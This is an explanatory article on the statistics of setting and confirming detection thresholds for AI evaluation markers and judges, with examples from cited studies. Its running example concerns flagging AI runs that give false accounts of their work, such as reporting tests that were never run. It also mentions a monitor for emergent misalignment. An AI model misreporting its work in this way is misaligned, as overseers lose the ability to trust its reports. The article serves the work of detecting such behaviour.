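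Minimising the total number of errors is a poor rule for rare events because it sets *C*_F equal to *C*_M, which lets the common class dominate. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) uses data on state-led mass killings in which only 60 of 6,365 observations precede a killing, so a forecaster who never predicted one would be right 99% of the time.

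The tester in the example has a fixed limit, so the appropriate rule is to

maximise *H*(*c*) subject to *F*(*c*) ≤ *α*,

with *α* at 5%. This gives a cutoff of 80, where the marker flags one control and catches 11 of the 20 false accounts. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach, after the two who developed the same idea for hypothesis tests. With 20 controls the observed false-alarm rate can only be a multiple of 5%, so no cutoff has an observed rate of, say, 3%. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated text in disaster monitoring, deals with this honestly. It considers only the cutoffs at which some decision changes, doesn't interpolate between them, and reports the threshold as undefined if none meets the limit.

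### Starting from stakeholders' risk tolerance

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (Sarmah, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to set the limit *α*, adapted from how banks and asset managers review a model's risks before they use it. The method applies to scores that rate a language model's output, such as how faithfully an answer reflects its source document. The developer lists what could go wrong in the particular application, then asks the people who will bear the consequences how much of it they would tolerate, for example by having them choose between hypothetical trade-offs. The developer translates their answers into acceptable rates of false positives and false negatives before collecting labelled examples, fitting the cutoff to some of them and checking it on the rest.

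This is the right order, because a developer who has already seen the curve will be tempted to find its best-looking point acceptable. But the first step is the least developed. Sarmah and colleagues leave measuring risk tolerance to future work, and their example loosely translates a tolerance for 5% hallucinated answers (ones that the source doesn't support) into a 95% confidence level. Users experience the share of hallucinations among the answers that pass, which depends on how common hallucinations are overall. Suppose a cutoff lets through 5% of hallucinated answers and 90% of sound ones. If 20% of all answers are hallucinated, about 1.4% of those that pass will be, but if 80% are, about 18% will be. Stakeholders who say "5%" may mean the share of hallucinated answers that pass or the share of passing answers that are hallucinated, so the developer should ask which.

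### Why the chosen point looks too good

The observed curve differs from the true curve, the one that unlimited data would give. By chance, the sample makes the marker look better than it is at some cutoffs and worse at others. A tester who chooses the highest observed point is more likely to pick a cutoff where the marker looks too good than one where it looks too bad, so the chosen point tends to lie above the true curve.

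Leeflang, Moons and colleagues measured the effect in a 2008 simulation of medical tests, *Bias in Sensitivity and Specificity Caused by Data-Driven Selection of Optimal Cutoff Values*. At the best cutoff, the true sensitivity (hit rate) and specificity (1 minus the false-alarm rate) were both 84%. When the researchers chose the cutoff from the data, the estimates averaged about 90% in samples of 40 subjects and 86% in samples of 200. The exploratory sample in the invented example is as small as the 40-subject samples.

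The estimate is too high, and the chosen cutoff is also worse than the best one. *Overrating Classifier Performance in ROC Analysis* (Cilluffo, Fasola and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulation to separate the two effects. One of its scenarios has samples of 50 people and the same true accuracy as the 2008 simulation.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible cutoff | 84.1% | 84.1% | 0.68 |
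| Chosen cutoff, as it appears in the sample | 86.6% | 87.4% | 0.74 |
| Chosen cutoff, in the whole population | 83.8% | 81.6% | 0.65 |

About two thirds of the gap between 0.74 and 0.65 comes from estimates that are too high, and one third from a misplaced cutoff. The overestimation is smaller than in the 2008 simulation, probably because Cilluffo and colleagues tried only 30 evenly spaced cutoffs, so there was less chance that one would look good by luck. When they fitted the cutoff on part of each sample and estimated its accuracy on the rest, the estimates were nearly correct on average.

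Even a worthless marker looks somewhat informative after a sweep. *A novel nonparametric approach for estimating cut-offs in continuous risk indicators* notes that the highest Youden index is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Its behaviour under pure chance is well understood. With 20 runs of each kind, no tied scores and a marker whose suspicious direction the tester fixed beforehand, the probability that the best index reaches at least *k*/20 is

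C(40, 20 − *k*) / C(40, 20),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The best index of a worthless marker therefore averages 0.17, although its true value is 0, and reaches 0.30 about 17% of the time.

The cutoff varies a lot from sample to sample. Thiele and Hirschfeld (2023), in *Confidence intervals and sample size planning for optimal cutpoints*, cite a review in which 27 studies of the Beck Depression Inventory questionnaire arrived at 17 different "optimal" cutoffs between 7 and 27. One of the studies had only six patients with depression. Some of the differences may be real, since the studies covered different groups of people, but with so few cases large differences would arise anyway.

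Many cutoffs near the top of the curve score almost the same. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), a monitor predicts a model's rate of emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow task) and raises an alarm if the prediction is above a threshold. On a criterion that weights false alarms more heavily than misses, a threshold of 5% scored 93.6% and one of 6% scored 93.4%. The researchers chose 6% because it had a lower miss rate. But the threshold also defines which models count as dangerous, so raising it removes the models between 5% and 6% from the dangerous group, which makes the classification easier and partly explains the lower miss rate.

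Statisticians already know about this mistake, but it persists. Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn’t fit all*, reviews medical research on test accuracy and concludes that researchers often derive and evaluate a threshold on the same data and seldom acknowledge it. Reviewers often rate such studies as having a low risk of bias because they see a threshold and assume the researchers set it in advance.

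### The highest of 20 control scores

If the tester fixes a limit on false alarms, they can calculate the uncertainty exactly. The most cautious cutoff based on the controls is the highest of their 20 scores, which is 85 for the judge rating. The marker flags only runs that score above this cutoff, so the observed false-alarm rate is zero.

A fresh control run brings the total to 21. If the scores are continuous, so that ties don't occur, and the runs are independent and of the same kind, each run is equally likely to have the highest score. The fresh run therefore has a 1/21 chance of exceeding the other 20, so the expected false-alarm rate is about 4.8%, just below the target.

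An average inside the target doesn't mean that this particular cutoff is. The true false-alarm rate exceeds some value *r* only if all 20 controls scored below the level that a share *r* of controls exceeds, and the probability of this is

(1 − *r*)^20.

If a tester chooses a cutoff that gives no false alarms in a sample of 20, the chance that its true false-alarm rate exceeds the 5% target is 0.95^20, or about 36%. The chance that the true rate is at least 10%, twice the target, is about 12%.

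The cutoff that the fixed-limit rule selects is worse. It accepts one false alarm in 20, and if the tester places it at the second-highest control score, the expected rate on fresh controls is 2/21, or 9.5%. In general, the true rate above the *k*-th lowest of *n* control scores follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions for proportions, with an average of (*n* + 1 − *k*)/(*n* + 1). *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) uses this result to set cutoffs. For *n* = 20 it gives:

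| Controls flagged in the sample | Observed rate | Expected rate on fresh controls | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.8% | 36% | 12% |
| 1 | 5% | 9.5% | 74% | 39% |
| 2 | 10% | 14.3% | 92% | 68% |

More data makes the errors smaller, but the simple rule can still choose a cutoff that exceeds the limit. Tong and colleagues generated 1,000 sets of 1,000 cases, about half of them controls, and for each set chose the lowest cutoff with an observed false-alarm rate of at most 5%. Only about half of these cutoffs had a true rate below 5%. Averaging the rate over five subsets of the controls, a form of cross-validation, didn't help. An estimate that is right on average can still be too low about half the time, so a tester who accepts any cutoff with an estimate of exactly 5% will exceed the limit about that often.

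Their solution adds a margin by having the tester choose the lowest control score for which the probability of exceeding the limit is at most some small *δ*. If both the limit and *δ* are 5%, even the highest control score satisfies this only when 0.95^*n* ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 59 controls. A limit of 10% with the same *δ* requires 29, and a limit of 5% with *δ* at 10% requires 45. (Tong and colleagues mistakenly swap these last two figures.) With 20 controls, the tester can't promise a bound below the 13.9% calculated earlier.

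*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) studies rules that may decline to give a verdict on doubtful cases, and shows that even a score that separates the two classes still needs a minimum number of labelled cases before the rule can pass its error checks. The tester in the example can collect more control runs, accept a looser limit or accept more doubt. Collecting more control runs is usually the easiest option because ordinary honest runs are plentiful, although reviewers still have to check them.

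The calculation assumes that the tester used none of the 20 controls to build the marker. If the tester trained the probe on data that included those controls, the probe will tend to give them unusually low scores, which makes their highest score too low a cutoff for fresh runs. Tong and colleagues avoid this by training the classifier on one half of the controls and setting the cutoff on the other half. Here, that would leave the tester only ten controls for setting the cutoff.

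### Smoothed and model-based cutoffs

The ordinary method treats every bump in the observed curve as real. A tester can reduce the influence of individual runs by smoothing the curve or by assuming that the scores follow a particular distribution.

The simplest model assumes that each group's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution). If both curves have the same spread, the Youden index is highest halfway between the two means. With average judge ratings of 40 for the controls and 70 for the false accounts, the cutoff would be 55. If the spreads differ, the best cutoff is where the two curves cross between the means. Fitting the curves uses all 40 scores, while the ordinary method depends mostly on the few runs near the cutoff.

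*cutpointr* (Thiele and Hirschfeld, 2020) compared seven methods on simulated data, with 10,000 samples in each of 108 scenarios, and measured how far each estimated cutoff was from the true best one. On bell-shaped data, the ordinary method was about as accurate with 1,000 observations as the normal model was with 30. On skewed data, the normal model gave wrong cutoffs, and more data doesn't fix this because the model converges on the wrong value.

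Other methods assume less about the shape:

| Method | How it works | When it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap averaging | Redraws the sample many times with replacement, fits a cutoff to each and averages them | Less accurate than spline smoothing when the groups are well separated and the sample is larger |
| Spline smoothing by a generalised additive model | Fits a smooth curve to the Youden index across cutoffs | Less accurate than bootstrap averaging in small samples with weak separation |
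| Local regression | Fits the index separately around each cutoff | Follows chance bumps too closely when there are many distinct scores |
| Kernel smoothing | Blurs each score into a small bell curve before comparing the groups | Depends on a choice of how much to blur, and applies only to the Youden index |

For 40 runs with unknown distributions, bootstrap averaging is probably the safest choice. It needs no assumption about their shape, also works with the cost-weighted rule, and has few settings the tester could adjust until the result looks good.

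These comparisons concern the Youden index, where an imprecise cutoff often does little harm because the curve is flat near its highest point. In the simulation by Cilluffo and colleagues, the cutoff typically varied by about a third of a standard deviation, which lowered the index by only 0.03. The same shift matters much more when the false-alarm rate has a fixed limit. If scores follow a bell curve, lowering a cutoff set for a 5% false-alarm rate by 0.35 standard deviations raises that rate to nearly 10%.

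A tester can also use a statistical model to set a stricter limit than 20 controls can support by themselves. For a 1% rate, the tester could assume a bell curve and place the cutoff 2.33 standard deviations above the controls' average. But the true rate then depends on the shape of the extreme tail, where the tester has no data. If the scores actually follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones, the true rate at that cutoff is about 3.6%, even if the tester knows the average and standard deviation exactly. Many markers, such as the number of phantom tests, probably have a distribution closer to exponential than to a bell curve.

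Using the wrong formula can distort a cutoff more than assuming the wrong distribution. One method that Sarmah and colleagues list sets the cutoff at the average score plus or minus *z* × *σ*/√*n*, where *z* is a constant for the chosen confidence level, *σ* is the standard deviation and *n* is the number of examples. This formula gives a confidence interval for the average, not a range that contains most individual scores. With thousands of examples the interval shrinks almost to the average, so a cutoff at its lower end would reject a large share of ordinary answers. Sarmah and colleagues report that the method gave no useful thresholds and attribute this to the scores forming two clusters, but it would also fail if the scores followed a bell curve.

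Flexible models need more data than simple ones. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested ways of converting AI judges' essay marks to a human scale. Without correction, the typical error was 191 points. Adding a constant to each judge's marks, fitted on 100 human-scored essays, reduced it to 160, and fitting the constant on only ten essays gave 167. A more elaborate conversion, which matches the two sets of marks percentile by percentile, overfitted and had an error of 178. At a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of essays before the constant was added and 10% afterwards. But it then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong. A good fit can correct a judge's consistent harshness, but not its errors in ranking the essays.

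### Choosing among markers and prompts

The tester also has to choose among the five markers. The best marker's result is partly luck, so choosing it adds to the optimism that already arises with a single marker. This added optimism is known as the winner's curse.

Suppose all five markers have a true hit rate of 50% at their cutoffs, and their errors are independent. Each will catch about 10 of the 20 false accounts on average, but the best of the five will catch about 12.6, so a tester who picks the best marker will report a hit rate of about 63%. Picking the best also inflates the results of worthless markers. After a sweep of cutoffs, the best Youden index of one worthless marker averages 0.17, but the best of five averages 0.30, and the chance that at least one of the five reaches 0.30 is about 60%. The effect is smaller if the markers are correlated, because they offer fewer separate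 chances of a lucky result.

A tester who tries several wordings of the instructions to the judge and keeps the best is also selecting among candidates, even if the report mentions only the final wording. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect of such selection in a procedure in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four rewrites, and the procedure scored them on between 8 and 256 items. The researchers then measured the winner's accuracy on held-out data, where the share of its measured advantage that remained was about what a simple model of random noise predicts.

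In the simplest version of such a model, the expected true advantage is the measured advantage multiplied by

*V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance of the candidates' true accuracies and *E* the variance due to the limited number of items. Suppose that the prompts' true accuracies are around 70% with a standard deviation of 3 points. On 16 items, *E* corresponds to a standard deviation of about 11.5 points, and the ratio is 0.06. A prompt that scores 10 points above average is then really about 0.6 points better. On 256 items the ratio is 0.52, and about 5 of the 10 points are real. Scoring all the prompts on the same items removes some of the noise from the comparison, so the true figures may be somewhat better. Still, a tester with 20 false accounts can't expect to tell good prompts from slightly better ones.

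This kind of correction makes the winner's score more realistic but can't show which candidate is best. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) finds this for public rankings of language models, where correcting the scores reduced the inflation but nearly tied models were still hard to rank. If two of the five markers catch 12 and 13 false accounts, the tester may as well choose the cheaper one.

### Tied scores

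The calculation for the highest of 20 controls assumes that no two runs have the same score. Judges that give marks out of 10 and markers that count things produce ties, which leave the tester fewer cutoffs to choose from.

When many notes share a score, moving the cutoff by one point can change the false-alarm rate by a large amount. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives an example from checking AI-written clinical notes for errors. One version of a judge gave nearly all of the clean notes in its test set a score of exactly 10, so the researchers flagged any note below 10. On 174 real notes in which people had found nothing wrong, this rule flagged 44.2%, because only 97 scored 10. Another 54 scored 9, so lowering the cutoff by one point reduced the false-alarm rate to about 13%. Lowering it by another point reduced the rate to 5.2%, and no cutoff gave a rate between these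 values. At the 5.2% cutoff, the judge still detected 32.2% of the notes with errors. A second judge had a false-alarm rate of 1.1% when notes below 7 were flagged and 49.4% when notes below 9 were flagged. It did not match the first judge's detection rate at any cutoff within the 5% false-alarm limit.

When scores tie, it also matters whether the marker flags runs above the cutoff or runs at or above it. Suppose the highest of the 20 control ratings is 80 and the judge, which often gives round numbers, gives exactly 80 to 10% of honest reports. Flagging only ratings above 80 protects against false alarms at least as well as calculated for continuous scores, but flagging 80 as well adds 10 percentage points to the false-alarm rate. Thiele and Hirschfeld found that statistical packages differ on this and on whether they place the cutoff on an observed score or midway between two. In a sample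 of 40, the choice can change the verdict on new runs, so the tester should state the full inequality.

Strict limits can leave no useful cutoff. Sarmah and colleagues applied their method to 7,703 answers that people had labelled as hallucinated or sound, using three software packages that score faithfulness from 0 to 1. Many scores were exactly 0 or exactly 1. For one package, the developer required 95% of sound answers to pass, which led to a cutoff of 0, at which every answer passes, hallucinated or not. A more sophisticated method, conformal prediction, returns every label that is plausible at the chosen confidence level, so it can return both "hallucinated" and "sound". With another of the packages, it produced the same cutoff at confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 97.5%, so the stakeholders' choice among those levels would not have changed any verdict. It returned both labels for about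 63% of the answers.

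## Confirming a frozen threshold on held-out data

A cutoff fitted to 20 control runs has an uncertain false-alarm rate, and further analysis of the same runs can't resolve that uncertainty. To estimate the rate, the tester freezes the rule and counts its errors on new runs. The calculation is simple, but getting enough suitable new runs is harder.

### The test, step by step

Suppose the tester has settled on the judge rating and freezes this rule: flag a run if the judge, reading the report once, rates it above 85. The limit on false alarms is still 5%. The confirmatory test then goes as follows.

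1. Freeze the rule, including the version of the judge model, its instructions and the exact inequality.
2. Fix the number of fresh control runs *n*, the confidence level, and the verdict for every possible count of false alarms.
3. Draw *n* fresh control runs, each on a different task that nobody used in exploration.
4. Have reviewers check all of them against the logs before anyone sees the ratings.
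5. Apply the rule and count the false alarms, *x*. If the judge returns no rating for a run, count that run as a false alarm.
6. Calculate the upper bound on the true false-alarm rate.
7. Give the verdict agreed in step 2.

Step 4 keeps reviewers from biasing the false-alarm count. If they know which runs the marker flagged, they may search those runs harder, and a flagged run no longer counts as a false alarm once they find a false account in it.

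The bound in step 6 is the rate *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*^*i* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *i*) = 0.05, summed from *i* = 0 to *x*.

At that rate, *x* or fewer false alarms would occur only 5% of the time. Statisticians call this Clopper–Pearson bound exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The usual bell-curve approximation is unreliable here. With no false alarms, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the tester knew the rate perfectly.

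If *x* is 0, this is the calculation that gave 13.9% for 20 runs. With 59 fresh control runs and no false alarms, the bound is 4.95%, so the tester can claim a false-alarm rate below 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 runs, the bound would be 5.03%.

The tester also needs new runs that show the behaviour, because a marker that never flags anything would always pass this test. If the frozen rule flags 10 of 30 new false accounts, the same method gives a lower bound of about 19% on the hit rate. That is well above the 5% limit on false alarms, so a flag is evidence of the behaviour. But the miss rate could still be as high as 81%, so the absence of a flag would be only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

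### How many control runs to draw

A sample of 59 requires few runs, but a good marker can easily fail the test. A marker with a true false-alarm rate of 1%, one-fifth of the allowed rate, has a 0.99^59, or about 55%, chance of producing no false alarms in 59 runs. The tester can improve these odds by drawing more runs and allowing a few false alarms. Each row below shows the smallest sample that keeps the upper bound under 5%.

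| Fresh control runs | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% | 44% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% | 63% |

In the example, a review takes an hour, so going from the first row to the second adds 34 hours of reviewers' time. That is probably worth it for a marker that took weeks to develop. A marker with a true rate of 2% is unlikely to pass in any row, and a tester who expects a rate that close to the limit should plan for several hundred runs.

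The tester must choose the row before starting. Suppose the tester begins with 59 runs, gets one false alarm, then draws 34 more runs and uses the second row. A marker with a true rate of 5% would then have two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing would rise from just under 5% to about 7.5%. Two-stage plans are legitimate if the tester fixes both stages in advance and makes the limits stricter to compensate.

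### What a failed test means

If one of the 59 control runs is a false alarm, the upper bound rises to 7.8% and the rule fails. But the lower bound, calculated the same way, is only 0.09%, so the true rate could easily be within the 5% limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is above 5%, the tester would need at least 7 false alarms. A good plan therefore has three verdicts: confirmed at 0 false alarms, unresolved from 1 to 6, and rejected at 7 or more.

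Passing is much stronger evidence than failing. A marker with a true false-alarm rate of 1% is about 277 times as likely to pass the 59-run test as one with a true rate of 10%, while the worse marker is only 2.2 times as likely to fail it. Testers should always publish the number of false alarms, because it is more informative than the verdict. Exactly one false alarm fails the test, but that result is about 25 times as likely under a true rate of 1% as under 10%, so it is evidence in the marker's favour.

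Many failures come from the cutoff rather than the marker. The cutoff of 85 is the highest rating among the 20 exploratory controls, so the rule passes only if none of the 59 new runs scores higher. The probability of this is 20/79, or 25%, by the same ranking argument that gave 1/21 for a single fresh run. With the cutoff of 80, which one exploratory control exceeded, the rule would pass only 6% of the time. These odds don't depend on how good the marker is. A tester with few exploratory controls should set the cutoff some distance above the highest of them and accept more misses.

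After a failure, the tester may treat the 59 runs as exploratory data and use them to improve the rule. The new rule then needs new held-out runs.

### What "held out" can mean

A confirmation run can differ from the exploratory runs in several ways, and its conclusion generalizes only across the things that differed. The table lists these kinds of difference from weakest to strongest.

| What is new | What a pass supports |
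|---|---|
| Runs | The error rate holds when the same model repeats the same tasks |
| Items | It holds on other tasks of the same kind |
| Prompts | It doesn't depend on one wording of the instructions |
| Models | It holds for another model, such as a larger one |
| Model families | It doesn't depend on one developer's training data and methods |

A threshold can hold at one of these levels and fail at another. Running a new model on the old tasks tests only whether the threshold carries over to that model. It won't show whether the tester tuned the threshold to those tasks. The most informative design changes several things at once. The strictest test uses a model that hasn't been released yet, because nobody can have tuned the threshold to it.

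Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested rules for cutting short a language model's reasoning once its answer seems settled. They divided mathematics problems into 60% for training, 20% for development and 20% for testing, with no overlap. For the final check, they used the held-out test problems, new random seeds and two models they had not used to choose the rules. One was over four times the size of the development model it resembled, and the other had a different architecture. The two models were slightly less independent of the development models than this suggests, because both, like one of the two development models, had been trained on the output of the same larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

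The same study shows why prompts should be treated as a separate level. At fixed points in the reasoning, it used two different wordings to ask the model for its current answer. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time. A stopping rule tuned to one wording could therefore behave quite differently with the other, even on the same model and problem.

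The sample size at each level is the number of new items tested at that level, such as runs or models. If a marker meets its limit on all three new models tested, the upper bound on the share of models where it would miss the limit is 63%. Hundreds of runs on each model make the three verdicts more reliable, but the sample size for models is still three.

### Repeated runs of one item

The binomial formula assumes that the marker has an independent chance of making an error on each run. Runs of the same task break this assumption because whatever confuses the marker about the task is present in every run.

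In an extreme case, a marker always raises a false alarm on 10% of tasks, perhaps those whose logs contain an unusual file format, and never on the others, so its true false-alarm rate is 10%. A tester who draws one run from each of 60 tasks has a 0.9^60, or 0.2%, chance of seeing no false alarms, while one who draws ten runs from each of six tasks has a 0.9^6, or 53%, chance. If neither sees a false alarm, both would report "0 of 60" and an upper bound below 5%, but the second has only six independent observations, for which the bound is 39%.

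Repeated runs of the same task are usually only partly correlated. To approximate how many independent runs they are worth, testers commonly divide the total number of runs by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same task. With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, 60 runs are worth about 11 independent ones. Testers rarely know *ρ*, so one run per task is the safest design. If they must repeat tasks, they can count a task as a false alarm when any of its runs raises one, and apply the binomial formula to tasks rather than runs.

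Grading a single item differently can change several results at once. In the study by Mo and colleagues, two versions of the grading software disagreed about one problem, where a correct answer listed two terms in a different order from the answer key. That problem appeared in six of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and seed, so the disagreement moved the accuracy in all six by one percentage point and the overall average by 0.33 points.

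### Dividing scarce data

Every run the tester keeps for confirmation can't be used to find a good rule. If the cutoff is the highest exploratory control score, the tester can use the ranking argument above to compare the benefits of different splits. Suppose the tester has 200 control runs.

| Exploratory controls | Held-out controls | False alarms allowed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
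| 141 | 59 | 0 | 70.5% |
| 107 | 93 | 1 | 78.5% |
| 76 | 124 | 2 | 76.4% |
| 47 | 153 | 3 | 66.1% |

A roughly even split does best here, and the second and third rows differ little. The table does not include misses, which tend to increase with more exploratory controls because the highest control score tends to rise, making the cutoff stricter and letting more false accounts through. Runs with the behaviour need to be split separately. They are often scarcer than controls, and a tester with only 40 of them might reasonably use half to choose the marker and half to estimate its hit rate.

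Without a split, the same data are used to choose a candidate and to evaluate it, which can make an ordinary confidence interval unreliable. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews methods for drawing valid conclusions about something chosen using the same data. In one of its simulations, one candidate was truly better than the rest, and the researchers calculated an ordinary 90% confidence interval for whichever candidate scored highest. The interval contained the winner's true value 93.6% of the time when the best candidate won, but never when another candidate won by luck.

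If the data are split, an ordinary interval calculated on the held-out part is valid whichever candidate was chosen, because that part is independent of the exploratory part. It stays valid even if the exploration was informal and unrecorded, as it is in most work on AI evaluations. However, if half the runs go to exploration, only half the information remains for the final estimate, and anything the exploratory runs could still have contributed to it is lost.

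Some alternatives use all the data for both selection and confirmation, and correct for the selection mathematically. The most direct one calculates the distribution of the winning score given that it won. This requires knowing exactly how the tester chose the winner, and the intervals can be extremely wide when the top scores were close. Neufeld and colleagues also describe "data carving", which selects on part of the data and then uses whatever information the selection left unused. It has more power than plain splitting, but little software exists for it.

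Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation*, work out when it is better to select and evaluate on the same data than to split it. Their method places a band around the whole distribution of scores for each selected candidate, and widens the band by an amount that depends on how many candidates there were and how many the user kept. By their formula, a tester who keeps one of five markers and wants 95% coverage does better reusing the data only if splitting would leave less than about 44% of it for evaluation. For one rule chosen from 3,520, the figure falls to about 24%. An even split leaves 50%, so splitting is better in both cases.

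These bands are also too wide for small samples. With 59 held-out runs, the band from splitting extends 17.7 percentage points to each side, and narrowing that to 5 points takes 738 runs. But the band holds at every cutoff simultaneously, so the tester could choose the cutoff after seeing the scores. The correction for reuse also depends on knowing the number of candidates. If the tester invented a sixth marker after looking at the data, nobody can say how many others they might have invented.

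### What happens when testers reuse held-out data

A held-out set gradually loses its value as a tester reuses it. If a rule fails and the tester adjusts the judge's instructions and tries again on the same runs, those runs have influenced the rule. Over several rounds, the tester slowly fits the rule to the held-out set.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which every configuration of a system had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, and was scored on 500 items. The best of 3 configurations scored 1.5 points above its true accuracy, and the best of 50 scored 4.0 points above. When one team reported its best of 50 and another its best of 3, the first team scored higher in 94% of the simulations, although neither system was better. In a related simulation with 50 equal configurations, an ordinary 95% interval around the winner's score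 contained its true value only 49.3% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high.

The simplest way to avoid overfitting to a held-out set is to use it only once. The reusable holdout, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015, allows repeated use by limiting how much the tester learns each time. The tester never sees the held-out data. Software compares the rule's scores on the exploratory and held-out data. If the scores roughly agree, it returns only the exploratory score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out set. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. It can give only a fixed number of these noisy answers, after which the held-out set can no longer be used.

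This works for large datasets, where the noise can be small compared with the differences of interest. It doesn't suit the invented example, because each of the 59 runs accounts for 1.7 percentage points. Noise large enough to hide a single run would make it impossible to tell whether the false-alarm rate is 2% or 6%.

### Repeating the split: SIREN

A single random split is partly a matter of luck, since a different half of the data might have favoured a different candidate. SIREN, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, repeats the split and averages the results. It starts after a search has produced a shortlist of configurations, such as ten prompts, and needs a pool of items that the search did not use. The user then:

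1. divides the pool at random into a scoring half and an evaluation half;
2. calculates each configuration's average score *S* on the scoring half and gives it a weight proportional to exp(*S*/*τ*), where *τ* controls how strongly the weights favour the best one;
3. averages the configurations' scores on the evaluation half, using these weights;
4. repeats the first three steps, ten times in the main experiments, and averages the results.

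To get a confidence interval, the user estimates how much each item contributed to the final figure, both directly through the evaluation half and indirectly by shifting the weights. A bootstrap then gives each item a random multiplier thousands of times and records how much the total varies. In each repetition, an item keeps the same multiplier across all splits, whichever half it falls in, because the items are the independent observations, not the runs or splits.

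In simulations with pools of 100 to 2,000 items, nominal 95% intervals contained the correct value between 93.9% and 95.9% of the time. Using five splits instead of one narrowed the intervals by 22%, and using ten narrowed them by only another 4%. Coverage fell as low as 89.8% when all the weight went to the top configuration in each split, instead of being assigned gradually, and the two leading configurations were close but not equal.

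Zhang and colleagues also applied SIREN to eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. They searched for better prompts using random search and the DSPy software package, each with four budgets. The table shows the average distance, in percentage points, between the reported scores and a common reference.

| Subject and search method | Best score on the same data | One split | SIREN |
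|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +1.48 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.37 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.73 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.43 | −0.20 |

The researchers also checked how often each method correctly showed whether the prompts found by search beat the default prompt. Reporting the best score was right in 109 of 176 cases, using one split was right in 121, and SIREN was right in 167.

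These figures overstate SIREN's advantage. The reference score was computed with SIREN's own weighting rule, averaged over 100,000 splits of the same answers, so the comparison mostly shows that averaging over ten splits gives nearly the same result as averaging over 100,000. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, the other methods' gaps combine real optimism with a difference in what they measure. That difference may be large, because with *τ* at 1, as in these experiments, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 10% more weight. SIREN's figure is therefore close to the plain average of the shortlisted prompts, while a developer would normally deploy the best one. The simulations are better evidence that the method works, because the researchers knew the true values.

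SIREN adds nothing to the binomial bound once a tester has frozen a single rule, because there is no choice left to correct for. It is useful earlier, when the tester still has several candidates and wants to know how well the whole procedure of choosing among them performs. It also needs a fair amount of data, since its intervals were 13 to 19 points wide in the simulations with 100 items.

### A search in which no rule passed

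The early-stopping study by Mo and colleagues, from September 2026, shows how strict confirmation can affect the results of a large search. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. One proposal for saving money is to ask the model for its current answer at intervals and stop once several answers in a row agree. The researchers defined 3,520 versions of this rule, varying how many answers had to agree, how often the model was asked and how early it could stop. They applied every version to the same stored reasoning from 18 combinations of two models, three mathematics benchmarks and three random seeds.

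Before looking at the held-out results, they fixed three pairs of thresholds, each with a maximum accuracy loss and a minimum token saving. A rule also had to save tokens in at least 80% of the combinations (70% for the loosest pair).

| Criterion | Largest loss of accuracy | Smallest saving | Smallest loss among agreement rules that save enough | DEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 1.0 points | 10% | 2.66 points | Loses 0.33, saves 28.2% |
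| Balanced | 2.0 points | 20% | 6.17 points | Loses 1.03, saves 29.6% |
| Token-efficient | 3.5 points | 30% | 11.8 points | Loses 2.75, saves 31.9% |

None of the 3,520 rules met any of the three criteria on the development problems. The last column shows that the criteria could be met. DEER, an existing method that stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, met all three on the development problems, the test problems and both new models. (One sentence in an appendix reports that DEER did not meet the conservative criterion, which conflicts with the paper's tables.) The researchers also didn't relax their limits for a close case. A rule that used DEER's measure of confidence at their own checking points saved 13.9% of tokens and slightly raised accuracy, but it failed because it saved tokens in only 14 of the 18 combinations (78%).

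On the training problems, 478 of the agreement rules met the conservative criterion, but none of them passed on the development problems. Researchers with only the training data could have reported hundreds of rules as safe.

Optimism probably explains only part of this collapse. The development set contained six problems from AIME24, one of the benchmarks, and each of the 18 combinations had equal weight. Losing one of those problems, for one model and one seed, therefore lowered a rule's overall accuracy by 0.93 points, nearly the entire conservative allowance. Agreement rules also seem to have done unusually badly on the development problems. The mildest setting of CertaIndex, a published rule of this kind, lost 18.1 points on the training problems, 31.6 on the development problems and 16.6 on the test problems. Some of the 478 rules may thus have failed by chance, as a good marker can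 fail a 59-run test.

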